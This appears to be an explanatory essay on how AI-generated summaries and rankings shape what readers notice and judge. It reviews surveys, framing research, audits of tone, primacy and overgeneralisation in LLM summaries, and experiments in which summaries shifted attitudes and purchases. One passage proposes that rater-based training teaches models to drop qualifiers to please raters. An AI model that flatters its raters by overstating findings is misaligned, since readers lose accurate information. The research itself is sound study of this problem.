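# How AI summaries and rankings affect what people notice, how they judge, and what they aim for

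## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to test it

AI summaries and AI rankings both reduce a large body of information to what one person can take in. A summarising system replaces one or more texts with a shorter one. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. A ranking system gives each item a score and shows the items in order of score, as search engines and social media feeds do. Both save people time, often a lot. Some researchers and philosophers also suspect that both change the people who rely on them, mildly by causing them to miss things, or more strongly by leading them to pursue fewer aims and judge by fewer criteria.

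Suppose a shopper finds a vacuum cleaner with forty customer reviews. Above the reviews, the shop shows a five-sentence summary of them written by a language model. According to the summary, buyers like the quiet motor and the low weight, and some find the dust container small. The shopper reads only the summary and orders the machine. Six of the forty reviewers had complained that the manufacturer sells no spare parts, but the summary doesn't mention this, so the shopper doesn't know about the problem and has no reason to suspect that anything was left out. A person who reads a ten-line digest of the day's news and no newspaper is in the same position.

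Comparing the summary with all forty reviews exaggerates the loss, because few shoppers would have read them all. Without the summary, this shopper might have read only the top three, chosen by a ranking system, and the first complaint about spare parts might have been in the thirty-first. The fair comparison is between the summary and whatever the person would otherwise have read, which for news may be nothing.

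### How many people read AI summaries

Many people meet these systems on a search page. An AI answer is text that a language model writes from retrieved documents and that a search page shows above its links. Google calls its version AI Overviews, and it also offers AI Mode, where the user can have a conversation with the search engine. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put AI Overviews at over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode at over 1 billion. These are the company's own counts, and someone can be counted as a user without reading anything. Google had combined the two products by the time of its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, it is also merging traditional search into the same experience, so it is getting harder to tell a summary from a ranked list on the screen.

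How often a search produces an AI answer depends largely on Google. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so the changes they found can't be due to people asking different things. The number of countries with AI answers rose from 7 to 229, and the share of queries that produced one in the United States rose from 42% to 67%. Phrasing also mattered, since across all countries in 2025, questions produced an AI answer 60% of the time and searches for a particular website only 12%. The researchers drew their queries from collections of real searches but chose the mix themselves, so 67% is not the share for all American searches.

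Surveys give more direct evidence of what people do with the answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Sixty per cent said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they do not, and 10% were unsure. *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 72% of adults under 30 said they read them, compared with 38% of those aged 65 and over. The question was whether people ever read such summaries, so someone who has read only one could truthfully answer yes.

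In an earlier survey, which Pew Research Center published in October 2025, 65% of US adults said they saw AI summaries at least sometimes, including the 45% of all adults who saw them often or extremely often. The 65% is for seeing summaries and the later survey's 60% is for reading them, so the difference does not show a decline. Among people who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or none. A fifth found the summaries extremely or very useful.

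Results elsewhere are similar. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers about 2,000 people in each of six countries. On average, 54% had seen an AI answer in the previous week, ranging from 29% in France, where Google had not launched AI Overviews, to 70% in Argentina. Half of those who saw the answers trusted them, and many said they check answers on health or politics against other sources. These are self-reports and don't measure what people click on.

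Fewer people get news from chatbots. In Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the institute's yearly *Digital News Report*, said that 10% of respondents worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the past week and that 1% called AI their main source. Around a third of those who use chatbots for news ask for summaries. Press Gazette (2026), citing the same yearly report, says that a fifth of people trust chatbot answers, while 37% trust the news generally. Ross Arguedas added that trust is far higher among people who use chatbots for news, so the low average may reflect the views of people who have little experience with them.

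None of these figures measures influence, because a person can half trust a summary and still have no other information to base a decision on.

The figures also combine very different degrees of delegated filtering, which means letting a system decide what information reaches one's attention. Someone who types a question has chosen the subject. Pichai also announced Daily Brief, a morning digest that draws on a user's inbox, calendar and tasks, ranks the items by priority and suggests next steps. The user hasn't asked about anything in particular, so the software selects the subjects too.

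### Agenda-setting, framing and primacy

Worries about selection and wording are much older than language models, and three findings from before the web still supply most of the vocabulary.

Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. The political scientist Bernard Cohen suggested in 1963 that the press influences the first much more successfully than the second. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the result in 1972. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much emphasis the news media used by those voters gave each issue. Across five main issues, the correlation between media emphasis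 and the voters' concerns was about +0.97, where +1 would be a perfect match. To explain this, they proposed that readers judge how much an issue matters from the amount of information in a story and the story's position.

Five issues in one town are weak evidence for a general law, and a correlation at a single moment could just as well mean that editors follow their readers. Later work helped with both problems. Researchers who interviewed voters nine times over the 1976 campaign also found strong effects. For the 1960s, there was a correlation of +0.78 between news magazines' coverage and Americans' answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of attributes, meaning which features of an issue or a candidate receive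 attention. This version fits the vacuum cleaner example more closely, because the summary gives prominence to noise and weight and contains nothing that would bring repairs to mind.

An attention effect is a change in which items or aspects a person notices, caused by selection or order. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording or emphasis while the facts stay the same. The standard demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. Under the cautious programme, 200 people would be saved. Under the risky one, there was a one-third probability that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody would. The expected number of survivors is 200 under both. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the cautious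 programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the cautious programme, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the cautious programme.

The result depends on the two versions containing the same facts, which is hard to ensure outside a questionnaire. An AI summary usually drops some facts and rewords others. If readers of the summary judge differently from readers of the source, the cause may be the wording or the missing facts. To show that framing caused the difference, an experiment has to keep the facts the same in both versions.

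Primacy bias is extra weight given to what comes first. The classic case is in Solomon Asch's 1946 paper *Forming Impressions of Personality*. Asch read one group the traits "intelligent", "industrious", "impulsive", "critical", "stubborn" and "envious", in that order, and read another group the same list in reverse. People who heard the good traits first tended to describe an able person with some faults, while those who heard "envious" first tended to describe someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities. A language model may show a similar bias by drawing more heavily on the opening of a source than on its middle. A person who then reads the model's text may give extra weight to its first sentence, which can add to the model's bias.

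### Beliefs, attitudes, goals and standards

The strong claim is about goals and standards, and most experiments measure something else. The shopper's case keeps the terms apart.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that this vacuum cleaner's dust container is small. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as liking this vacuum cleaner more than its rival. A goal is something a person is trying to bring about, such as a clean flat by Friday or a machine that will still work in ten years. A standard is a criterion a person uses to judge whether something is good, important or well supported, such as "A good appliance is one I can repair" or "I don't believe a complaint until several people have made it".

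Beliefs and attitudes can change a lot while goals and standards stay the same. In the disease problem, respondents in both groups presumably wanted as few deaths as possible, and nothing in the experiment suggests that rewording the options changed this, yet their choices reversed. Agenda-setting studies come closer to showing a change in standards, since the importance a voter attaches to an issue can serve as a standard for judging candidates. But McCombs and Shaw recorded only a ranking of concerns during one campaign.

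A rough way to distinguish the cases is to tell the shopper, after the purchase, that no spare parts exist. If the shopper says "I wish I had known that", the summary affected a belief and through it the decision, but the shopper's standard is unchanged. If the shopper used to care about repairs and now seems not to mind, the standard itself may have changed. Even then, one would want to see the same indifference about another product, such as a kettle or a bicycle, because people are also good at defending a purchase they have already made.

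### The claim in five links

With these terms the strong claim comes apart into five links.

1. *The system selects and rewords.* Software leaves out part of the source, changes the emphasis or wording of what remains, or puts some items so far down a list that few people reach them. Researchers can check this without any human readers, by comparing the output with the source.

2. *The reader looks no further.* The shopper does not scroll down to the reviews, and does not pick up the missing point from a friend or another shop either. Records of what people open bear on the scrolling, though much less on the friend.

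3. *Judgement moves.* The reader ends up with a different belief or attitude from the one that they would otherwise have had. Testing this takes a comparison group, and the choice of comparison (the full text, a ranked list, a summary by a person, nothing) can decide the answer.

4. *Goals or standards move.* The shopper stops treating repair as something that matters in an appliance, or a reader of digests comes to count as important whatever digests usually contain. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simplified and usually numerical version of a person's values comes to dominate their practical reasoning, belongs here.

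5. *The change persists.* It outlasts the session and shows up in choices that the person makes without the system.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. For example, Aral and colleagues found less variety in AI answers than in traditional search results in every category of information they examined. They also warn of effects on human judgement, but they base that warning on separate experiments with human participants, because a comparison of outputs can't show how people respond to them. Similarly, 60% of Americans say they read AI summaries, but we can't tell from that figure how many of them read further afterwards.

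A chain of this kind is also less likely to hold than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links held in half of the cases in which all the earlier ones held. The whole chain would then hold in one case out of 32, or about 3%. For a product with billions of users, 3% is still a very large number of people, and someone who reads summaries every day runs the risk again each time. The claim could therefore be important even if the rate per reading were low, but a low rate would be hard to detect in an experiment where a few hundred people read one summary each.

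A change in people's choices may last only as long as they keep using the system. If the shopper reads a summary before every purchase, the same omission can recur each time, and the shopper's standards will seem to have changed for good. Without the summaries, the shopper may start asking about spare parts again. Only a study that removes the system can distinguish this from a lasting change in the person. This matters because a better summary would fix the omission but might do little to reverse a lasting change.

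The chain is not the only possible route, because a summary that proposes next steps could influence what a person sets out to do without first changing any of their beliefs about the world. Each link can also have the opposite effect. If the five sentences had mentioned spare parts, a shopper who had never thought about repairs would have gained a criterion that the top three reviews might not have supplied.

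## What a language model keeps, drops and rewords when it summarises

A point can drop out of a summary at several stages, some of them before the language model starts writing. In the vacuum cleaner example, the six complaints about spare parts may never have reached the model, or the model may have received them but left them out in favour of the quiet motor. The shopper sees the same five sentences in either case, but a developer who wants to fix the omission needs to know where it happened.

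### Where the selection happens

A language model writes from its context, which is all the text it receives before it starts, including standing instructions from the company that runs the product, the user's request and the source itself. The context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, can take about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Larger models take far more, but a long enough source still won't fit. The software around the model then has to cut the source, or have the model summarise it in pieces and then summarise those summaries. If the summary of one piece leaves out a complaint, the final summary can't include it.

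An AI answer also depends on which documents the search system retrieves, and a poor choice can make even a faithful summary misleading. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), gives an example. When asked about bird flu, Microsoft's assistant Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 as its source for the claim that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

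The model then produces the summary one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context and the words it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. The model doesn't have to list the source's points and choose which to drop, though a developer can ask it to. The summary can leave out the spare parts simply because other words were more likely at every step, and then there is no record of the omission.

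A text's position in the input and the model's training affect which words the model is likely to use in a summary. Models often make better use of text near the start or end of a long input than text in the middle. They also learn what people usually put in a summary from the abstracts, headlines and blurbs in their training text. Developers then usually adjust the model using ratings from people who compare its answers. If the raters like short, confident answers, the model will tend to give them to everyone, including a shopper who cares much more about repairs than the raters did.

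The user's instruction matters too. In the BBC and EBU study, each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own material where possible, then asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT, told to use Radio-Canada, answered that the war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity, told to use the Belgian broadcaster VRT, answered that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The products and languages also differed, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit lists inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording among the assistants' faults. But users want some sensitivity, because a Belgian reader may well find the European side of the story more useful.

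### One review, three summaries

Even a perfect summariser that sees the whole source has to choose what to leave out. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a customer's review of a Samsung tablet, about 220 words long. The reviewer first praises the price, the apps and the home pages, then complains that 8 GB of storage is barely enough and that the extra storage doesn't work as expected. After mentioning occasional connection problems, the reviewer says the tablet is light, can be very fast, and plays things well from the cloud. The reviewer doesn't mention returning the tablet until the last paragraph, and adds there that the speakers are unimpressive and the battery drains quickly.

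Here are three ways to cut this to one sentence:

- *By how much space the reviewer gives each point:* "A fun, light tablet with plenty of apps, though 8 GB of storage is barely enough."
- *By what the reviewer did in the end:* "The buyer is returning this tablet because it has too little storage and the extra storage often fails."
- *By what a reader who wants to stream films needs to know:* "It plays things well from the cloud, but it drains its battery and sometimes has connection problems."

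All three sentences are accurate. A shopper might buy the tablet after reading that it is fun and light, but probably not after reading about the return. The review alone isn't enough to decide which sentence is best, because that depends on what the summary is for. Whoever writes the summary, or trains the model that writes it, has to apply some standard of what matters in a review, and the reader doesn't see that standard.

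GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, cut the review to 45 words. Its summary mentions the apps, storage, connection, battery and the return, but leaves out the reviewer's remark about enjoying the tablet most of the time. The researchers count this as altered framing, though the summary seems reasonable.

### An audit of tone and position

Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published this work as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, then computed two rates.

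The first is for changes of tone. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The rate is the share of pairs in which the labels differ:

framing-change rate = (1/*n*) × Σ I(*label of source i* ≠ *label of summary i*)

Here *n* is the number of pairs, Σ sums over all of them, and I is 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 160 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their source, the rate is 16%.

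The primacy rate is for extra emphasis on the beginning. The researchers split each source into thirds and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. If *b* is the summary's similarity to the first third of its source and *m* its similarity to the middle third, then:

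primacy rate = (1/*n*) × Σ I(*b* > *m* + 0.05)

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that, on average across six models, 26.42% of summaries had a different tone label from their source, and 10.12% were closer to the source's first third than to its middle by more than the threshold. Four of the models are old, and Gemma-3-27B is the only large one that anyone can download. An earlier version, which covered only the four older models, had lower averages of 21.86% and 5.94%. The results for individual models come from that version and from Alessa and colleagues' replies to their peer reviewers.

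| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B (2025) | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

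How much of this is bias depends on how well the two rates measure it, and there are good reasons for doubt about both.

Sentiment is a poor measure of framing. A framing effect requires the facts to stay the same, and the audit doesn't check whether they do. The sentiment label can also change when the summary is fair. GPT-4o-mini labelled the tablet review neutral and its summary negative, but the reviewer was returning the tablet, so "negative" is arguably the better label for both. And the audit can miss important omissions. A positive summary of forty mostly positive vacuum cleaner reviews would pass even if it didn't mention spare parts.

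Labelling errors add to the problem. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If its errors were independent, about 15% of pairs would contain at least one wrong label (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15), and most of those would count as changes of tone. GPT-4o-mini probably often mislabels a review and its summary in the same way, so fewer pairs would be wrongly counted as changes. Even so, GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models appeared to change the tone of 14.5% to 16% of reviews, and some of those changes are likely to be labelling errors.

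For the four older models, we also know the direction of the label changes. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at 4% of reviews or fewer for each model and under 1% of interviews. Most changes were to or from neutral. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so these models removed praise more often than they added it. However, the summaries that the researchers later gave to shoppers in an experiment had changed to positive.

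The primacy rate has a different weakness, which is that a model can score worse on it even when its summaries are closer to the middle of the source. Gemma-3-27B has the highest rate on reviews, but its summaries are closer to the middle (0.896 on average) than those of any of the four older models (0.842 at most). They are even closer to the beginning (0.924). A reader who wants to know what the middle of a review contained would be better off with Gemma's summaries. The formula also leaves out the last third of the source. One peer reviewer objected that the threshold of 0.05 had no justification, and the authors described it as a simple heuristic.

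The authors argued that every part of a review or interview matters equally, so a summary shouldn't favour the beginning. The editor handling the peer reviews disagreed about interviews, saying that summarising would be pointless if all parts were equally valid. This seems right. People often put what matters most first, and a summary that follows them isn't biased. Another reviewer asked how often human summarisers change the tone of a text, and the authors agreed that their study doesn't answer this. It shows that the models often alter tone and emphasis, but not whether a careful person would do so less.

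### Fixes that helped and fixes that backfired

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 ways of reducing these faults, 15 for summaries and three for a separate fact-checking test. Some only add to the instruction, such as telling the model to preserve the original sentiment and not to omit the middle. Others give each third of the source an equal share of the summary, shuffle the sentences, or change the probabilities of certain words while the model writes. The detailed results are for Phi-3-mini and the two Llama models.

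On reviews, all 15 fixes lowered Phi-3-mini's rate of tone changes, which had been the highest. The best fix cut it from 34.5% to 22.5% by having the model explain its word choices as it went and rejecting words when the explanation revealed a problem. The same 15 fixes all raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate, from 14.9% to between 18.9% and 26.6%. The best fix for Llama-3-8B lowered its rate only from 14.5% to 13.6%. It made negative words less likely, which could also suppress complaints that belong in the summary.

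A plain instruction to avoid framing bias and preserve the sentiment had the most consistent effect on interviews, lowering the rate for all three models by about one percentage point. But on reviews it raised Llama-3.2-3B's rate by nine points.

The primacy rate improved in only one of the 90 combinations of 15 fixes, three models and two kinds of source. It fell from 5.4% to 4.2% for Phi-3-mini on reviews when the software adjusted the temperature during writing. Giving each third of the source an equal share raised the rate for Llama-3-8B on reviews from 7.0% to 15.1%. But the summaries' average similarity to the middle of the source also rose, from 0.837 to 0.904, so this fix worked by another reasonable measure.

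In the fact-checking test, asking models to state their confidence helped the two smallest. The score was the share of news items for which a model accepted the true version and rejected a negated one. For events after each model's training, Phi-3-mini's score rose from 8% to 29% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 15% to 23%, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 21% to 19%. According to UC San Diego's account, no method worked in every case, and some made the models less reliable in other ways. A developer would therefore have to test a fix on the specific model and kind of text before relying on it.

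### How qualifiers disappear from science summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether summaries of scientific texts drew broader conclusions than the originals, which is a more precise measure than tone. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

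A conclusion counted as broad if it had any of three features. The first was a generic claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no number or word like "many" to limit it. The second was the use of the present tense where the original reported what happened to a particular sample. The third was a recommendation to act where the original only described a result.

One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the dose, the duration, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds the word "safe". Readers who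 judge medical evidence by what a treatment was compared with, and for how long, can't do so from this summary.

Across all abstracts and models, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the systems, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those of the experts. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would put the models at about 68%, which is a little over twice the experts' share rather than almost five times.

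This provides the human comparison that the UC San Diego audit lacks, but the standard is high because specialists write *Journal Watch* for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press offices and marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate, so the models might do better in a comparison with press releases.

Overall, asking for accuracy made summaries worse by making broad conclusions more likely. According to Inside Higher Ed, the plain prompt asked for a summary of the main findings, while the accuracy prompt told models to stay faithful to the source material and not to introduce any inaccuracies. The odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 3.26. DeepSeek's summaries had a broad conclusion for 46 of 100 medical abstracts with the plain prompt and 87 with the accuracy prompt. The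 number rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Nobody knows why this happened. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test it and they warn against treating models as if they had human minds. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 did help, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Most people can't use this remedy, since the ordinary websites for these models often don't offer that setting.

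The researchers took the original as the standard, which is fair for a summary. They didn't judge whether any of the broad conclusions were justified, so the study doesn't show that they were false. More than half of the 200 original abstracts already had one. The researchers also counted putting "did not increase" into the present tense the same as calling a drug safe, which is a much larger change.

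### Errors of fact and errors of emphasis in news answers

When an AI assistant answers a question about the news, it searches for sources, selects from them and writes the answer. In the BBC and EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found a significant problem in 45% of them and a problem of some kind in 81%.

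A fifth of answers had significant problems with accuracy. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation, and some quotations appeared to be made up.

Significant problems were most common in sourcing, where they affected 31% of answers. These problems include missing links as well as claims that the cited page doesn't support, so the claim itself may still be true. Gemini accounts for much of the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the others. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster may have contributed. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini responded to it by naming the broadcaster without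 linking to its material.

Errors of emphasis were less common. The journalists found too little context in 14% of answers and opinion presented as fact in 6%. In 6% of the answers that drew on the broadcaster's own material, the assistant added a judgement that the source didn't contain. Since one answer can have several of these problems, the share with any error of emphasis is between 14% and about a quarter.

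Errors in attribution and wording affect a reader's judgement most directly. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's explanation as fact, though several economists had disputed it. In an answer for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". One search would reveal that an answer names the wrong pope, but a reader would notice the change from "preparation" to "experience" only by comparing the answer with its source, which few people would think of doing.

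The raters were journalists judging how assistants had treated their own employers' work. They know the material well, but their employers also compete with the assistants for readers. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and some of that variation may come from differences in how strict the raters were. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison, so we don't know how the same journalists would have rated a rival newsroom's summaries.

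### Whether newer models do better

The evidence up to mid-2025 is mixed. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and by its own ratings alone, the share of answers with a significant problem had since fallen from 51% to 37%. Errors of emphasis fell most, with too little context dropping from 22% to 13% and opinion presented as fact from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because one round had 362 answers and the other 237, and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round.

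Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite trend for science. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion, compared with 51 of LLaMA 2's summaries and 89 of those by the newer LLaMA 3.3. The researchers recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but its count also rose with each version, from 19 for Claude 2 to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ChatGPT-4.5 had only one more, at 41, and did differ significantly from the originals, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Claude is safe. Newer models weren't always worse, since ChatGPT-4.5's count was lower than the 65 for ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee used some models through their websites, where the temperature is unknown, which may explain part of the differences.

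One proposed explanation is training on human ratings. If raters give lower scores to answers that hedge, or that are exact but complicated, a model can learn to leave out qualifiers, and further training of this kind could strengthen the tendency. This hypothesis would explain how an assistant can get better at separating opinion from fact in the news while still turning "improved blood sugar in this trial" into "improves blood sugar".

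In the UC San Diego audit, the two models from 2025 also had higher rates for tone and primacy than the average of the four older models, though the doubts about those measures apply here too. None of the three audits includes a model released after August 2025, so their percentages shouldn't be quoted as error rates for the assistants people use now.

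## How a summary changes the reader's judgement and memory

A shopper who buys a vacuum cleaner after reading a summary of its reviews might also have bought it after reading the reviews themselves. To find out whether a summary changes people's judgement, researchers randomly assign them to read either the summary or something else, then compare the two groups' answers. Several experiments have found that it does, within minutes of reading. The effect ranges from a tenth of a point on a five-point scale to 32 percentage points in willingness to buy. Much of that variation probably comes from which summaries the researchers used and what they compared them with.

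### One-sided summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order. Four stressed health benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. A fifth of participants saw only these results. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers told GPT-4o to base the summary on the twelve results and emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

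The people who saw a summary therefore got no facts that the control group didn't have. The favourable summary of raw milk covered digestion, allergies, immunity and nutrition but mentioned no risks, though the results that stressed harms were still on the page.

Participants then rated the food or practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported restricting it. The table shows how far the summaries moved the average answer compared with the control group. Positive numbers mean a more favourable view. Cohen's *d*, in brackets, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' answers vary.

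| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| View on policy | +0.06 (0.04) | −0.34 (−0.23) |

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.25 means that the average reader of a favourable summary scored higher than about 60% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two kinds of summary moved attitudes in opposite directions, so their readers differed by about three quarters of a point on the attitude scale after seeing the same twelve results.

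Xu and colleagues directly compared the effects of favourable and unfavourable summaries and found no significant difference for any of the three outcomes. Their study therefore doesn't show that warnings are more persuasive than praise, even though only the unfavourable summaries had statistically significant effects on intentions and policy.

Where the summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms, and only the shift for harms was significant on its own. Intentions and policy views did not change significantly. This is some evidence for a primacy effect on attitudes, but it also suggests that a search company couldn't remove a summary's influence by putting it lower on the page.

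Favourable summaries had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. These patterns are less reliable than the main comparison because the researchers asked about familiarity and trust after participants had seen the page. Reading a summary could itself make someone feel more familiar with raw milk.

It is hard to say whether a real AI answer would have a larger or smaller effect. The experiment probably overstates the effect in one way, because a search company has no obvious reason to tell its model to leave out all the harms of raw milk, and a summary of both sides would sway readers less. It may understate the effect in other ways. Only people who said they had read the summary were asked to rate its usefulness, and roughly 1,200 of the 1,608 people with a summary on their page seem to have done so. If the rest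 ignored it, the effect on actual readers was about a third larger than the average for all 1,608. The mock page also showed opposing results beside the summary, and someone who reads only the summary on a real page wouldn't see such results.

No version of the page had a one-sided paragraph written by a human editor. Readers of a favourable summary in effect saw the benefits twice and the harms once, and that repetition might have had the same result whoever wrote the paragraph.

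### Ordinary and slanted accounts of history

People also ask chatbots questions when they aren't looking for advice. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work. The other was a campaign that began in 1968, when student groups called the Third World Liberation Front demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

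Participants read either Wikipedia's account of both events or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they first gave it liberal or conservative survey answers, presented as its own opinions. All the versions were factually accurate, according to the researchers. Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools and universities should use curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

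The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the default AI version (*d* = 0.14), 3.67 after the liberal version (*d* = 0.28) and 3.36 after the conservative one (*d* = −0.13). On this scale, 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal. The Wikipedia and default AI averages are a tenth of a point apart, on either side of 3.5. Shu and colleagues describe this difference as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is.

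The default version matters most here because nobody asked for a slant, but the evidence for its effect is the weakest. When the researchers analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, it had no significant effect on any group. This could be because real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the sample as a whole. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, and the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

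Even if the default version's effect is real, it doesn't show that GPT-4o is the biased source. Wikipedia isn't neutral either, and one could describe the same tenth-of-a-point difference as Wikipedia making its readers more conservative. The difference also may not be a framing effect in the strict sense, since two accurate accounts of a strike can include different facts.

These opinions are closer to standards for judging than most of what such experiments measure. Someone who comes to see strikes as an acceptable method may judge the next strike by that view, whereas someone who comes to view raw milk more favourably has only changed their mind about milk. But participants answered right after reading, and a slightly different answer about strikes doesn't show a lasting change in how a person judges them.

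### Review summaries that had turned positive

The most widely reported result comes from a shopping experiment that Alessa and colleagues added to their audit to test whether altered summaries affect people's decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in about 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

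The published abstract describes this as people being "32% more likely" to buy. The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62% more likely in relative terms (84 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.62). According to UC San Diego, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, so neither figure is the effect of an average AI summary. In every case, the model had wrongly summarized a neutral or negative review as positive.

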